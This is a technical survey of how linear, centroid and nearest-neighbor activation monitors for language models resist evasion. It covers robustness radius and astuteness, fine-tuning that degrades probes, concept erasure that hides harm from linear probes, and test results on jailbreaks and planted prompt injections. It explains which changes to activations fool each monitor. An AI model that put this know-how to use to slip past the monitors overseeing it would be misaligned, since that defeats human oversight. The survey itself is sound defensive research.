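# How well linear, centroid and nearest-neighbor activation monitors resist evasion

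## What an activation monitor is and what it means to evade one

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal state as the network runs and flags states associated with unwanted behavior. In a language model, that behavior might be help with a cyberattack or a deceptive answer. The main appeal of these monitors is that they add almost no computation, because the network computes its internal state anyway. Monitoring with a second language model is far more expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes activation monitors for cyber misuse, and its findings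 informed the ones that Google put into public versions of Gemini.

Classifiers that take little compute are usually simple, and simple classifiers have long been fooled. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US government taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, recounts that researchers were evading linear spam filters by 2004. The evidence on whether other kinds of simple classifier resist evasion better comes from theorems, experiments on image classifiers and experiments on language models, and a result of one kind does not automatically carry over to the others.

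### One text, from tokens to alarm

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a company's server. The software first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token.

The designer of a monitor has to choose which layer and which token position to read activations from. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the network. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared two positions across 15 language models: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the reply begins. The later position caught more harmful prompts than the earlier one. It caught 44%, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same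 false-alarm rate. But the gain tracked the models' own decisions to refuse. A monitor that mostly reflects those decisions is weak on harmful requests the model is willing to answer, which are the ones an operator needs it to catch.

The next step is pooling, which reduces a text's many tokens to a single score. The monitor might average the activations over the whole text, or score each token and keep the maximum. This choice matters a great deal for long texts. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the reply, calls in a person, or passes the text to a slower and better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that using a linear probe to decide which texts to pass on reduced the large classifier's computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

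The three monitors compute a score from an activation in different ways. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a constant. A centroid monitor compares the activation's distance to the average benign activation with its distance to the average harmful one. A nearest-neighbor monitor finds the k closest examples in a reference bank of labeled activations and takes a vote of their labels.

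Working versions are more complicated. Latent Guard, a centroid monitor that Mishra and colleagues re-implemented, compares angles instead of distances and averages the result over every layer. kNNGuard, the nearest-neighbor monitor in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026), uses a reference bank of only 50 examples per class, sets k to 13, and gives closer neighbors' votes more weight.

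### Recall at a fixed false positive rate, and AUROC

Harmful texts are rare in ordinary traffic, and a threshold that flags 1% of benign texts produces 10,000 false alarms per million of them, each of which someone has to deal with. Recall at a fixed false positive rate suits this situation. It is the share of harmful texts a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag a chosen share of benign texts, often 1%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out that this metric can matter more than the overall ranking when monitoring is expensive. Kramár and colleagues had the same concern when they chose their thresholds, so they gave a false alarm on everyday traffic a weight of 50 and a missed attack a weight of 5.

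AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It does not depend on a threshold. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses this definition for faulty tool calls, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful texts at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose it scores 1,000 benign texts and 100 harmful ones. Twenty of the benign texts (perhaps homework questions from a security course) score higher than every harmful text, and the other 980 score lower than every harmful text. The harmful text scores higher in 98,000 of the 100,000 benign-harmful pairs, so AUROC is 0.98. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor may flag only 10 benign texts, so the threshold must be above every harmful text's score, and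 recall is zero. At 2%, the monitor may flag all 20 high-scoring benign texts, so the threshold can be low enough to reach 100% recall.

Those numbers are invented, but real monitors behave similarly. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether a monitor could tell that an AI agent was about to carry out instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. This result needs some care because the test was small, the threshold turned out so strict that it raised no false alarms either, and the AUROC was measured on single attempts while the recall was measured on cases of up to ten attempts each. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at the 5% setting, with an actual false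 alarm rate of 0.66%.

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per task. Gao calculates that if a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, and an agent makes ten independent attempts at a harmless task, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

Recall at a 1% false positive rate depends on a threshold set by a handful of high-scoring benign examples. Cunningham and colleagues considered recall at a single false positive rate too noisy, so they averaged it over rates from 0.1% to 10%. Gao gives a formula for the smallest benign sample that can certify a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate stays under 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent benign examples. For a 1% limit, the same formula gives 299.

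### Three ways to fail

A monitor can fail even when nobody is attacking it, because the texts it sees in use differ from those it was trained on. On language models, this affects all three decision rules. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with mean pooling on short prompts. It missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks buried in very long prompts, in large part because it averages activations across the prompt. Ronchetti found that the AUROC of kNNGuard's activation score for harmful content fell from 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on texts of more than 1,000, which is close to guessing. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard, a centroid monitor, on reworded and reframed requests, using activations from the end of the instruction. A classifier that only weighs words and word pairs ranked the requests by harm better than Latent Guard did in all 15 models.

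Any user can cause this kind of failure by accident, without special access. The failure also doesn't adapt to defenses. When Ronchetti added a second reference bank of longer examples, the score rose from 0.554 to 0.722.

In the second kind of failure, the network's weights stay fixed and an adversary, who reacts to repairs, chooses the input to mislead the monitor. NIST calls this evasion and places it at deployment, after training. The adversary could be a user who types the prompt, or someone who never talks to the model but plants text in a web page or document that it will later read. Adversaries differ in how much they know. In the black-box case, they can submit queries and see what comes back, but know little else. In the white-box case, they know everything about the system, including its training data, which for a nearest-neighbor monitor would mean the reference bank. An attacker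 who can download the weights is somewhere in between, able to compute the activations but not necessarily the score of a monitor that the operator keeps private.

A good result on old attacks is only weak evidence that a monitor will avoid this second kind of failure. Cunningham and colleagues tested linear probes on prompts from human attackers who had been working against other models and did not know about the probes, and they acknowledge that probes might do worse under direct attack.

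The third kind of failure comes from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. The same text then produces different activations, and a monitor fitted to the old network may not fit the new one. Fine-tuning requires the access that NIST calls model control. The developer, customers of a public fine-tuning service, and anyone who downloads open weights all have it, although someone who runs the model at home can simply leave the monitor off. Fine-tuning specifically trains the model to evade the monitor only if the monitor's score is part of the training signal. An attacker could include the score for that purpose, but a developer could also include it with good intentions, by penalizing the network whenever the monitor raises a flag.

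Fine-tuning can weaken a monitor even without pressure to evade it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, froze the probes, and then updated the models. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, did so in 43%. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the activations but no longer along the direction the frozen probe uses.

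The threshold can also fail on its own. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze a linear probe and a threshold set for 1% false alarms, then tested them across public model updates. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would have missed the failure. Results like these are the baseline for studying fine-tuning against a monitor, because some of the damage would have happened even if the fine-tuning had not targeted the monitor.

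### Robustness radius and astuteness

Recall and AUROC measure how a monitor performs on a collected set of texts. When an adversary chooses the inputs, we also need to know how the monitor behaves on inputs near those texts. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) gives two definitions for describing this. It assumes a white-box adversary, who knows the training data and all the parameters but cannot interfere with training.

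The robustness radius of a classifier f at a point x is the shortest distance from x to a point that f labels differently:

ρ(f, x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

If the radius is 3, no change smaller than 3 can flip the decision, whatever method the adversary uses. This is a much stronger result than showing that particular attacks failed. However, a useless classifier can also have a large radius. For example, one that gives every point the same label has an infinite radius everywhere.

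Astuteness deals with this by requiring the right answer too. It is the share of examples (x, y), with y the true label, that the classifier gets right with a radius of at least r:

Ast(f, r) = Pr[ ρ(f, x) ≥ r and f(x) = y ]

Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten examples correctly, but three of those nine lie closer than r to a point that it gives the other label. Its accuracy is 90% and its astuteness at r is 60%. Wang and colleagues used these definitions to prove theorems about nearest-neighbor voting, and the results depend heavily on k.

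A monitor's astuteness is hard to measure because it requires a proven lower bound on the radius. Wang and colleagues approximate it in their experiments by testing resistance to standard attacks. This can overestimate astuteness but not underestimate it, since a better attack might have succeeded. Overall astuteness can also be misleading because harmful texts are rare. If one text in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything has an astuteness of 99.9% at every r. The relevant measure for evasion is therefore astuteness among the harmful examples alone.

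### The behavior has to survive

Evasion means that the unwanted behavior still happens and the monitor fails to flag it. If somebody rewrites a harmful request until it is harmless, they have not evaded the monitor, because the monitor should not flag a harmless request.

Careful experiments check that attacks still produce harmful replies. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite attack requests as stories, then used a second automated check to confirm that the reply to each story was still harmful. Cunningham and colleagues kept only the human-written attacks that had drawn a harmful response from the target model. This check is just as important for fine-tuning, because a network that has stopped producing harmful replies will also get low scores, which is what the developer wanted.

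The robustness radius is the distance from an activation to the nearest point that the monitor labels differently. It doesn't show whether any text produces that point, or whether a network in that state would still do the harmful thing. A small radius is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself prove that evasion is possible. A large radius rules out evasion through small changes to the activation, but a small change to the wording may move the activation a long way.

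### An example in two dimensions

Each activation in the two models that Ronchetti tested has 2,560 coordinates, which is too many to draw. Two coordinates are enough to show how the decision rules differ, and the same five points will illustrate every rule.

| Activation | Position | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0, 0) | known |
| Benign | (2, 0) | known |
| Harmful | (6, 0) | known |
| Harmful | (4, 4) | known |
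| New, in fact harmful | (4, 3) | hidden from the monitor |

The monitor learns only from the four known points. A linear probe draws a line between the two classes, a centroid monitor averages the two points in each class, and a nearest-neighbor monitor stores all four points as its reference bank. To make the new activation pass as benign, an adversary has to move it from (4, 3) to a point that the monitor labels benign, and the distance it has to move depends on the monitor's rule.

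## Linear probes: one direction decides

A linear probe gives an activation h the score

s(h) = w · h + b

where w holds the learned weights and b is the constant. The monitor flags the activation when the score is above zero. An operator who prefers another threshold can subtract it from b.

Logistic regression is the standard way to choose w and b. It turns each score into a probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. Confident wrong answers raise this loss the most. If some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, which happens easily with thousands of coordinates and a small training set, doubling w and b makes every correct answer more confident and lowers the loss further. The weights would then keep growing without limit, so a penalty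 on the length of w is added to prevent this. *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which compares linear, centroid and nearest-neighbor scores for the safety of prompts, fits its linear probes this way at every layer, after rescaling each coordinate by its spread in the training data.

### The robustness radius

Suppose an adversary changes the activation by δ. The new score is s(h) + w · δ. For a given length of δ, the product w · δ is largest when δ points along w, and it then equals ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a change of length at least

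ρ = |w · h + b| / ‖w‖

and a step of exactly that length, straight toward the boundary, gets there. The formula is exact. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) puts it for linear classifiers in general, no smaller change can flip the decision, and some change just beyond the radius always does. This is a proof, so it applies to language-model activations as much as to images.

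In the shared example, one possible probe flags any activation whose first coordinate is above 3. Its weights are w = (1, 0) and its constant is b = −3. The new harmful activation (4, 3) has a score of 1, and w has length 1, so the radius is 1.00. The shortest move to the boundary ends at (3, 3). That point is still much closer to the known harmful point at (4, 4), which is 1.41 away, than to the nearest benign one at (2, 0), which is 3.16 away, but this doesn't affect the score because the second coordinate has a weight of zero.

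The same is true of an activation with 2,560 coordinates. The score depends only on the activation's position along w, so moving it in any of the 2,559 directions perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. A change along w can therefore flip the verdict without altering the rest of the activation, possibly including whatever later layers use to write a harmful reply.

A probe with more confident outputs isn't necessarily harder to evade, because doubling w and b doubles every score but leaves every radius unchanged. A stricter false-alarm target requires a higher threshold, which moves the boundary closer to every harmful text that the probe still catches. In the example, raising the threshold from 3 to 3.5 reduces the radius at (4, 3) from 1.00 to 0.50.

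Random noise is a poor test of a linear probe's resistance to evasion, because a probe that withstands a lot of noise can still be flipped by a small, well-aimed change. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that with d coordinates, random noise has to be about √d times as large as a well-aimed change to flip a linear classifier, because most of the noise runs parallel to the decision boundary. If we tolerate flips in 1% of random directions, the paper's bounds put the ratio for 2,560 coordinates between 15 and 54.

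### What a larger margin buys

The margin of a linear rule is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. The rule in the example has a margin of 1.00, since (2, 0) and (4, 4) both lie one unit from the boundary. A support vector machine, which chooses the line with the largest margin, would flag points where twice the first coordinate plus the second is above 8. This rule has a margin of 1.79 and increases the radius at (4, 3) from 1.00 to 1.34.

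So the larger margin helped, but the new harmful activation is closer to the boundary than any of the four training points. This can happen because the margin is measured only on the training examples, so it doesn't guarantee how far a new text's activation will be from the boundary.

There is a more formal case for large margins. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training a support vector machine with a penalty on w is equivalent to a robust optimization problem, in which an adversary moves the training points to do as much damage as possible. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes out the formula. A penalty of λ‖w‖ corresponds to a total budget of λ, which the adversary can divide among the training points in any way. (The match is exact when no linear rule separates the training examples perfectly.)

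This protection is weaker than it sounds because the adversary's budget is shared across all the training examples. With 10,000 examples and a budget of 5, the adversary could move one example by 5 or all of them by 0.0005. Training also minimizes the total loss, so it may leave a high loss on one example if that lowers the loss on the rest, but an adversary at deployment only needs to move one new activation.

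Fawzi and colleagues proved that if the two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no mistakes, its average radius is at most half the distance between the class averages, however it was trained. In the shared example, the class averages are (1, 0) and (5, 2), which are 4.47 apart, so the limit is 2.24. The support vector machine's average radius equals this limit, while the simpler rule's is 2.00.

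Their toy problem shows how low the upper limit on a linear classifier's radius can be. Each image contains either one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal one. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the pixels' brightness. On two-by-two images with a brightness shift of 0.05, this classifier's radius is 0.1, and no other perfect linear classifier has a larger average radius. A quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction has an average radius of 0.71.

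Fawzi and colleagues measured a similar weakness on real images. A linear support vector machine distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s fairly well, but its average radius was about a tenth of the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of the other class.

As the brightness shift shrinks to zero, the class averages merge and the linear classifier's radius goes to zero with them.

### When the class averages coincide

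The exact result for merged averages comes from research on concept erasure, which edits a network's activations so that a classifier can no longer predict some attribute from them. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor of a binary label has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor if and only if the two classes have the same average activation. They call this condition linear guardedness.

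The theorem assumes that the averages are finite and that both classes occur with positive probability. It also assumes that the loss is never negative and is convex in the score, which means that the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of the two losses. Log loss and squared error meet these conditions, but the number of classification errors does not. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the two classes.

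One half of the proof assumes that the harmful and benign classes have the same average activation. Because the score is linear, a class's average score is the score of its average activation, so both classes also have the same average score. By convexity, a predictor's average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average score. A predictor that always outputs that score therefore does at least as well.

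For the other half, suppose the best constant predictor is optimal for log loss. Then no small change to the weights, starting from zero, can lower the loss. With p the share of harmful examples and m₀ and m₁ the benign and harmful averages, the slope of the loss at zero weights is

p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁)

Since p is strictly between 0 and 1, the slope is zero only if the averages m₀ and m₁ are equal. If they differ, a small step along m₁ − m₀, the same direction a centroid monitor uses, lowers the loss.

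In a second small example, two benign activations lie at (0, −1) and (0, 1) and two harmful ones at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), so both classes average (0, 0). Logistic regression sets w to zero and gives every activation a 50% probability of harm. A centroid monitor cannot separate the classes either, because every activation is equally far from both averages.

Now a new harmful activation arrives at (2.5, 0). The closest stored example is the harmful one at (3, 0), at a distance of 0.5, while the benign ones are 2.69 away. A nearest-neighbor monitor with k = 1 gets the label right. (With k = 3, the two benign points would outvote the harmful one.)

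For a binary label, LEACE removes only one direction to make the two classes' average activations equal. On the data used to fit the edit, no linear probe trained with a convex loss can then learn anything about the label, even if the operator trains a new one after the edit.

### A useless probe and a useful direction

The theorem is about expected loss, but operators care about recall and AUROC. In the equal-averages example, a hand-drawn line that flags first coordinates above 1.5 would catch one of the two stored harmful points and the new one, with no false alarms. Logistic regression won't produce that line, because the line adds at least as much log loss at (−3, 0) as it removes at (3, 0).

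He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still rank examples informatively when the harmful and benign averages are equal. But a logistic probe fitted to the optimum outputs a constant in that case, so its AUROC on the fitting data is exactly 0.5. Suppose that on some coordinate every benign example sits at 0, nine harmful examples sit at 1, and a tenth sits at −9. The averages match and the fitted probe is useless, yet ranking examples by that coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.9. A fitted probe that performs at chance is therefore weak evidence that no linear direction would work.

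The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. On new data, sampling error leaves a small gap between the averages, and He and colleagues found that the squared gap grows with the ratio of coordinates to examples. A probe tested on new data may therefore do somewhat better than chance.

Averages that are equal overall can still differ within subgroups. He et al. tested this on chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE had equalized the averages for patients with and without a tube, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A monitor's designer might therefore fit a separate linear probe for each topic of request, but the evidence so far is from images.

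### What nonlinear readers recover

In the equal-averages example, the square of the first coordinate is 9 for both harmful points and 0 for both benign ones, so the activations still contain the information that distinguishes harmful from benign. Anything that can square a number can use that information, including the network's later layers, which are nonlinear.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that a little nonlinearity can recover information hidden from linear predictors. The paper describes data with one cluster in each quadrant of the plane, labeled so that linear predictors have nothing to use. A classifier that computes four linear scores and picks the highest can identify the quadrant, which determines the label. The researchers also edited biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model, until linear classifiers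 could barely predict the person's gender. Classifiers with four to eight such scores still recovered the gender perfectly.

The same pattern is less clear in newer models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, then trained a small neural network on the edited activations.

| Attribute | Accuracy after LEACE | Always guessing the commoner label |
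|---|---|---|
| Safety of a response | 73.2% | 51.0% |
| Gender | 74.3% | 53.9% |
| Sycophancy | 69.3% | 56.0% |

These averages hide large differences between models. For sycophancy, accuracy was 92.0% on Mistral-7B but 55.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is no better than guessing.

Nonlinearity alone does not make a monitor safe. In tests by Avitan and colleagues, the strongest method, which repeatedly edits activations against a nonlinear probe, reduced accuracy on safety to 51.2%. They caution that another kind of probe might still recover the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the general trade-off between linear erasure, which is provable but incomplete, and existing nonlinear methods, which erase more in tests but offer limited guarantees.

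### Shrinking the gap, and what it costs the network

A probe can become easier to evade even if the averages don't meet. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves that shrinking a direction without deleting it leaves every linear score available, because a refitted probe can compensate with larger weights. The refitted probe can keep its accuracy, but its radius shrinks. If the first coordinate in the shared example shrinks to a tenth of its size, the refitted probe flags values above 0.3, the new harmful activation is at 0.4, and the radius is 0.10 instead of 1.00. An operator who retrains a probe after fine-tuning and checks only its accuracy would miss the smaller radius.

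Closing the gap completely may also damage the network, and the unwanted behavior might not survive. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's encoding of biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they removed parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Hiding harm from linear probes would severely damage a network that depends on its linear representation of harm as heavily as LLaMA depends on parts of speech, but a network that depends on it as little as BERT's profession predictions depended on gender could behave much as before. Neither experiment involved harmful requests, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth for harm.

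## Centroid monitors: distance to class averages

A centroid monitor flags an activation h if h lies closer to the average harmful activation, μ₁, than to the average benign one, μ₀. This looks quite different from a weighted sum, but with ordinary straight-line distance it is a linear probe. If d₀ and d₁ are the distances from h to the benign and harmful averages, then

d₀² − d₁² = ‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀) · h + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

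Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the ‖h‖² term they share and leaves an expression that is linear in h. Halving this expression gives a linear probe with w = μ₁ − μ₀ and b = (‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²) / 2. The probe's boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two averages and crosses it at the midpoint.

The linear probe's formula then gives the robustness radius of a flagged activation:

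ρ = (d₀² − d₁²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₀‖)

In the shared example, the new harmful activation at (4, 3) has squared distances of 18 and 2 to the averages (1, 0) and (5, 2), so its radius is 16 / (2 × 4.47) = 1.79. The shortest move that reaches the boundary ends at (2.4, 2.2).

The support vector machine had a radius of only 1.34 at the same point. Its boundary runs in the same direction, but the centroid monitor's boundary lies closer to the benign points. The distance from the benign example at (2, 0) to the boundary therefore falls from 1.79 to 1.34.

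If a centroid monitor makes no mistakes on two equally common classes, its average radius is the largest any linear rule can achieve. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this limit is half the distance between the class averages. The average radius of any linear rule that makes no mistakes on such classes is half the gap between the averages measured along w, and that gap is largest when w points straight from one average to the other, as it does in a centroid monitor.

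The monitor may not meet the condition that it makes no mistakes. The procedure doesn't adjust w to reduce errors, and the two averages contain no information about how widely each class spreads around them.

### Mahalanobis distance with one shared covariance

Mahalanobis distance takes the spread into account. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which uses it to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), defines the distance from h to an average μ as

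d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Its inverse shrinks directions where activations vary a lot and stretches those where they vary little.

If both classes use the same Σ, the squared terms cancel as before and the rule is still linear, now with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, derive the exact radius for this case. With d₀ and d₁ now standing for Mahalanobis distances, the smallest ordinary change that flips the decision has length

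ρ = (d₀² − d₁²) / (2‖Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)‖)

In the shared example, using the spread within the two classes gives a rule that flags a point (x, y) when 5x + 3y > 18. The radius at (4, 3) rises slightly, from 1.79 to 1.89.

Switching to Mahalanobis distance can also shrink the radius a lot. Suppose the class averages are (0, 0) and (4, 0.4), and that in both classes the coordinates vary independently and normally, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. Ordinary distance mostly uses the first coordinate and mislabels about 16% of activations. Mahalanobis distance mislabels only about 1%, because it gives 40 times as much weight to the second coordinate, which hardly varies within a class. But the radius at the harmful average falls from 2.01 to 0.25, because the monitor is now much more sensitive to small changes in the second coordinate.

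Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same tension in nearest-neighbor classifiers. Existing methods for learning a Mahalanobis distance aim at accuracy on ordinary inputs, and can produce distances that are less robust than Euclidean distance. Training the distance to increase a proven lower bound on the radius instead improved robustness on six datasets, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs compared with the earlier methods. None of those experiments used a language model's activations.

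A shared covariance also doesn't help a monitor when the class averages are equal, for example after an edit like LEACE, because if μ₁ − μ₀ is zero, so is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

### Latent prototype moderation

The most thoroughly tested centroid monitor for language models is the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, which Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) present in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. It uses the activation of the prompt's last token at every layer. For each layer, it computes the average activation for benign prompts, the average for harmful prompts and one covariance shared by both classes. It then converts a prompt's Mahalanobis distances from the two averages into a probability of harm. A final step learns a weight for each layer's probability, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

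The monitor converts each layer's distances into a probability and adds up the probabilities across layers, so as a whole it is not strictly linear. But its output depends on only one number per layer, so a change perpendicular to a layer's w still has no effect on that layer's probability.

The researchers trained it on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and benign prompts, and tested it on eight datasets. They report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The table gives the average F1 over the eight datasets.

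| Model | Ordinary distance, last layer | Mahalanobis, last layer | Logistic regression | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.2 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| OLMo2 7B | 83.6 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 86.0 |

WildGuard, the best of the separate moderation models in the comparison, averaged 88.9. The centroid monitor needs far less compute, adding about 0.2 milliseconds to the 40 that Llama took to process a 256-token prompt.

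These scores are inflated because two of the eight datasets contain no benign prompts and a third is 90% harmful. A monitor that flagged every prompt would average about 71, and ordinary distance on a single layer scores only a few points higher on three of the four models. The full monitor does more than flag everything, since it raised false alarms only about 1% of the time on seven sets of harmless prompts, such as math problems and coding tasks.

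Averages also need little data. On Llama, 1,000 training examples gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 88.1 for the full set. But a monitor built on averages is slow to learn from a single new attack, because adding one example to a class of 10,000 moves the average by about a ten-thousandth of the distance to that example.

Some of the test prompts are jailbreaks, but their writers were trying to get past a language model's refusals. The datasets are older than the monitor, so the results don't show how well it would detect someone trying to evade it.

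### Holding out whole datasets

In the table above, the Mahalanobis rule beat logistic regression on three of the four models. Fomin (2026) got the opposite result with a harder test in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets, then trained each monitor on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each dataset in turn. This prevents a monitor from scoring well by recognizing the style of a dataset it has already seen. On the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, logistic regression classified 81.8% of prompts correctly, compared with 76.0% for a single-layer Mahalanobis monitor.

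Part of that gap comes from the threshold. The centroid monitor raised fewer false alarms than logistic regression on all five benign datasets. For example, it flagged 7.3% of ordinary emails, while logistic regression flagged 17.4%. Across the five datasets, the centroid monitor's false alarm rate was about 3%. Fomin also reports how much logistic regression catches when its threshold is set to allow the same rate, which is a fairer comparison.

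| Type of attack | Logistic regression | Centroid monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in emails, code or tables | 60% | 31–34% |
| Instructions planted in a tool's output | 88% | 100% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 54% | 84% |
| Jailbreaks | 56% | 62–69% |
| Direct harmful requests | 64% | 70% |

(The ranges are for groups in which one dataset also contains benign prompts, so its accuracy doesn't determine its recall exactly.)

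At similar false alarm rates, the centroid monitor catches more of every type of attack except the first, where it catches about half as many. That type makes up a large part of the collection, so it lowers the monitor's total. Fomin suggests that detecting embedded instructions requires a learned boundary, not just closeness to an average. This is plausible because an email with one planted sentence is still mostly an email, so its activation may be far from the average attack. Fomin's explanation would also account for the disagreement with Chrabąszcz and colleagues, whose eight datasets consist of requests typed by a user, with no planted instructions.

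Fomin cautions that testing a monitor on held-out datasets measures how well it works on unfamiliar text, not how well it resists an adversary who adapts to it.

### A covariance for each class

If each class has its own covariance, the squared terms no longer cancel. The difference between the squared distances now contains

hᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)h

and the boundary becomes a curve, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, or a pair of crossing lines. The monitor can then distinguish two classes by their shapes, even if their averages are the same.

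In the equal-averages example from the discussion of linear probes, the benign points (0, −1) and (0, 1) vary only in the second coordinate and the harmful points (−3, 0) and (3, 0) vary only in the first, so neither class's covariance matrix has an inverse. Adding 1 to both variances in each class makes the matrices invertible. The new harmful activation at (2.5, 0) then has a squared distance of 6.25 to the benign average and 0.63 to the harmful average, even though the two averages are the same point. With a radius of 2.00, the monitor flags this activation.

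Real activations require this kind of repair, known as shrinkage. A covariance matrix for 2,560 coordinates has about 3.3 million distinct entries, and a monitor with a separate matrix for each of two classes has to estimate twice that many. *TrajGuard* (2026), which monitors a language model's activations while it writes a reply, first reduces the number of coordinates and then fits a separate average and covariance, with shrinkage, to benign and malicious text. To choose layers, it measures how far a typical jailbreak's activation would have to move in each layer to leave the region that holds 90% of malicious examples. This distance is close to a robustness radius, and *TrajGuard* keeps the eight layers where it is largest.

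Fawzi and colleagues proved that the average radius of a quadratic rule is bounded by the distance between the two classes' matrices of second moments, which hold the average product of every pair of coordinates. For many datasets of interest, that distance is much larger than the distance between the class averages. But if the second moments nearly coincide, an accurate quadratic rule is as fragile as an accurate linear rule is when the averages nearly coincide.

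### Distance from normal

A one-class monitor stores the average and covariance of activations from normal text, without a harmful average, and flags any activation too far from the normal average. In the equal-averages example, a threshold of 2 on ordinary distance from the benign average would flag both harmful points and neither benign one. The new activation at (2.5, 0) is only 0.50 outside the boundary, so its radius is 0.50.

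Such a monitor needs no examples of an attack and can flag kinds it has never encountered. However, it measures how unusual an activation is, not whether the text is harmful, so it flags harmless but unusual text and misses harmful text with a typical activation. The detector in *Revisiting JBShield* even counts plainly worded harmful requests as normal, because it is designed to detect the unusual activations that jailbreaks produce.

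Tests with attackers who don't know about the detector can greatly overstate how well a centroid monitor resists evasion. On image classifiers, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector flagged every adversarial image made without regard to the detector but failed completely against an adversary who expected it.

### Certificates for several prototypes per class

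A class may also be too varied for a single average to represent it well. A nearest-prototype classifier can give each class several representative points, called prototypes, and assigns an input to the class of the closest one. In the equal-averages example, one benign prototype at (0, 0) and two harmful prototypes at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) classify every point correctly. The radius at (2.5, 0) is then 1.00.

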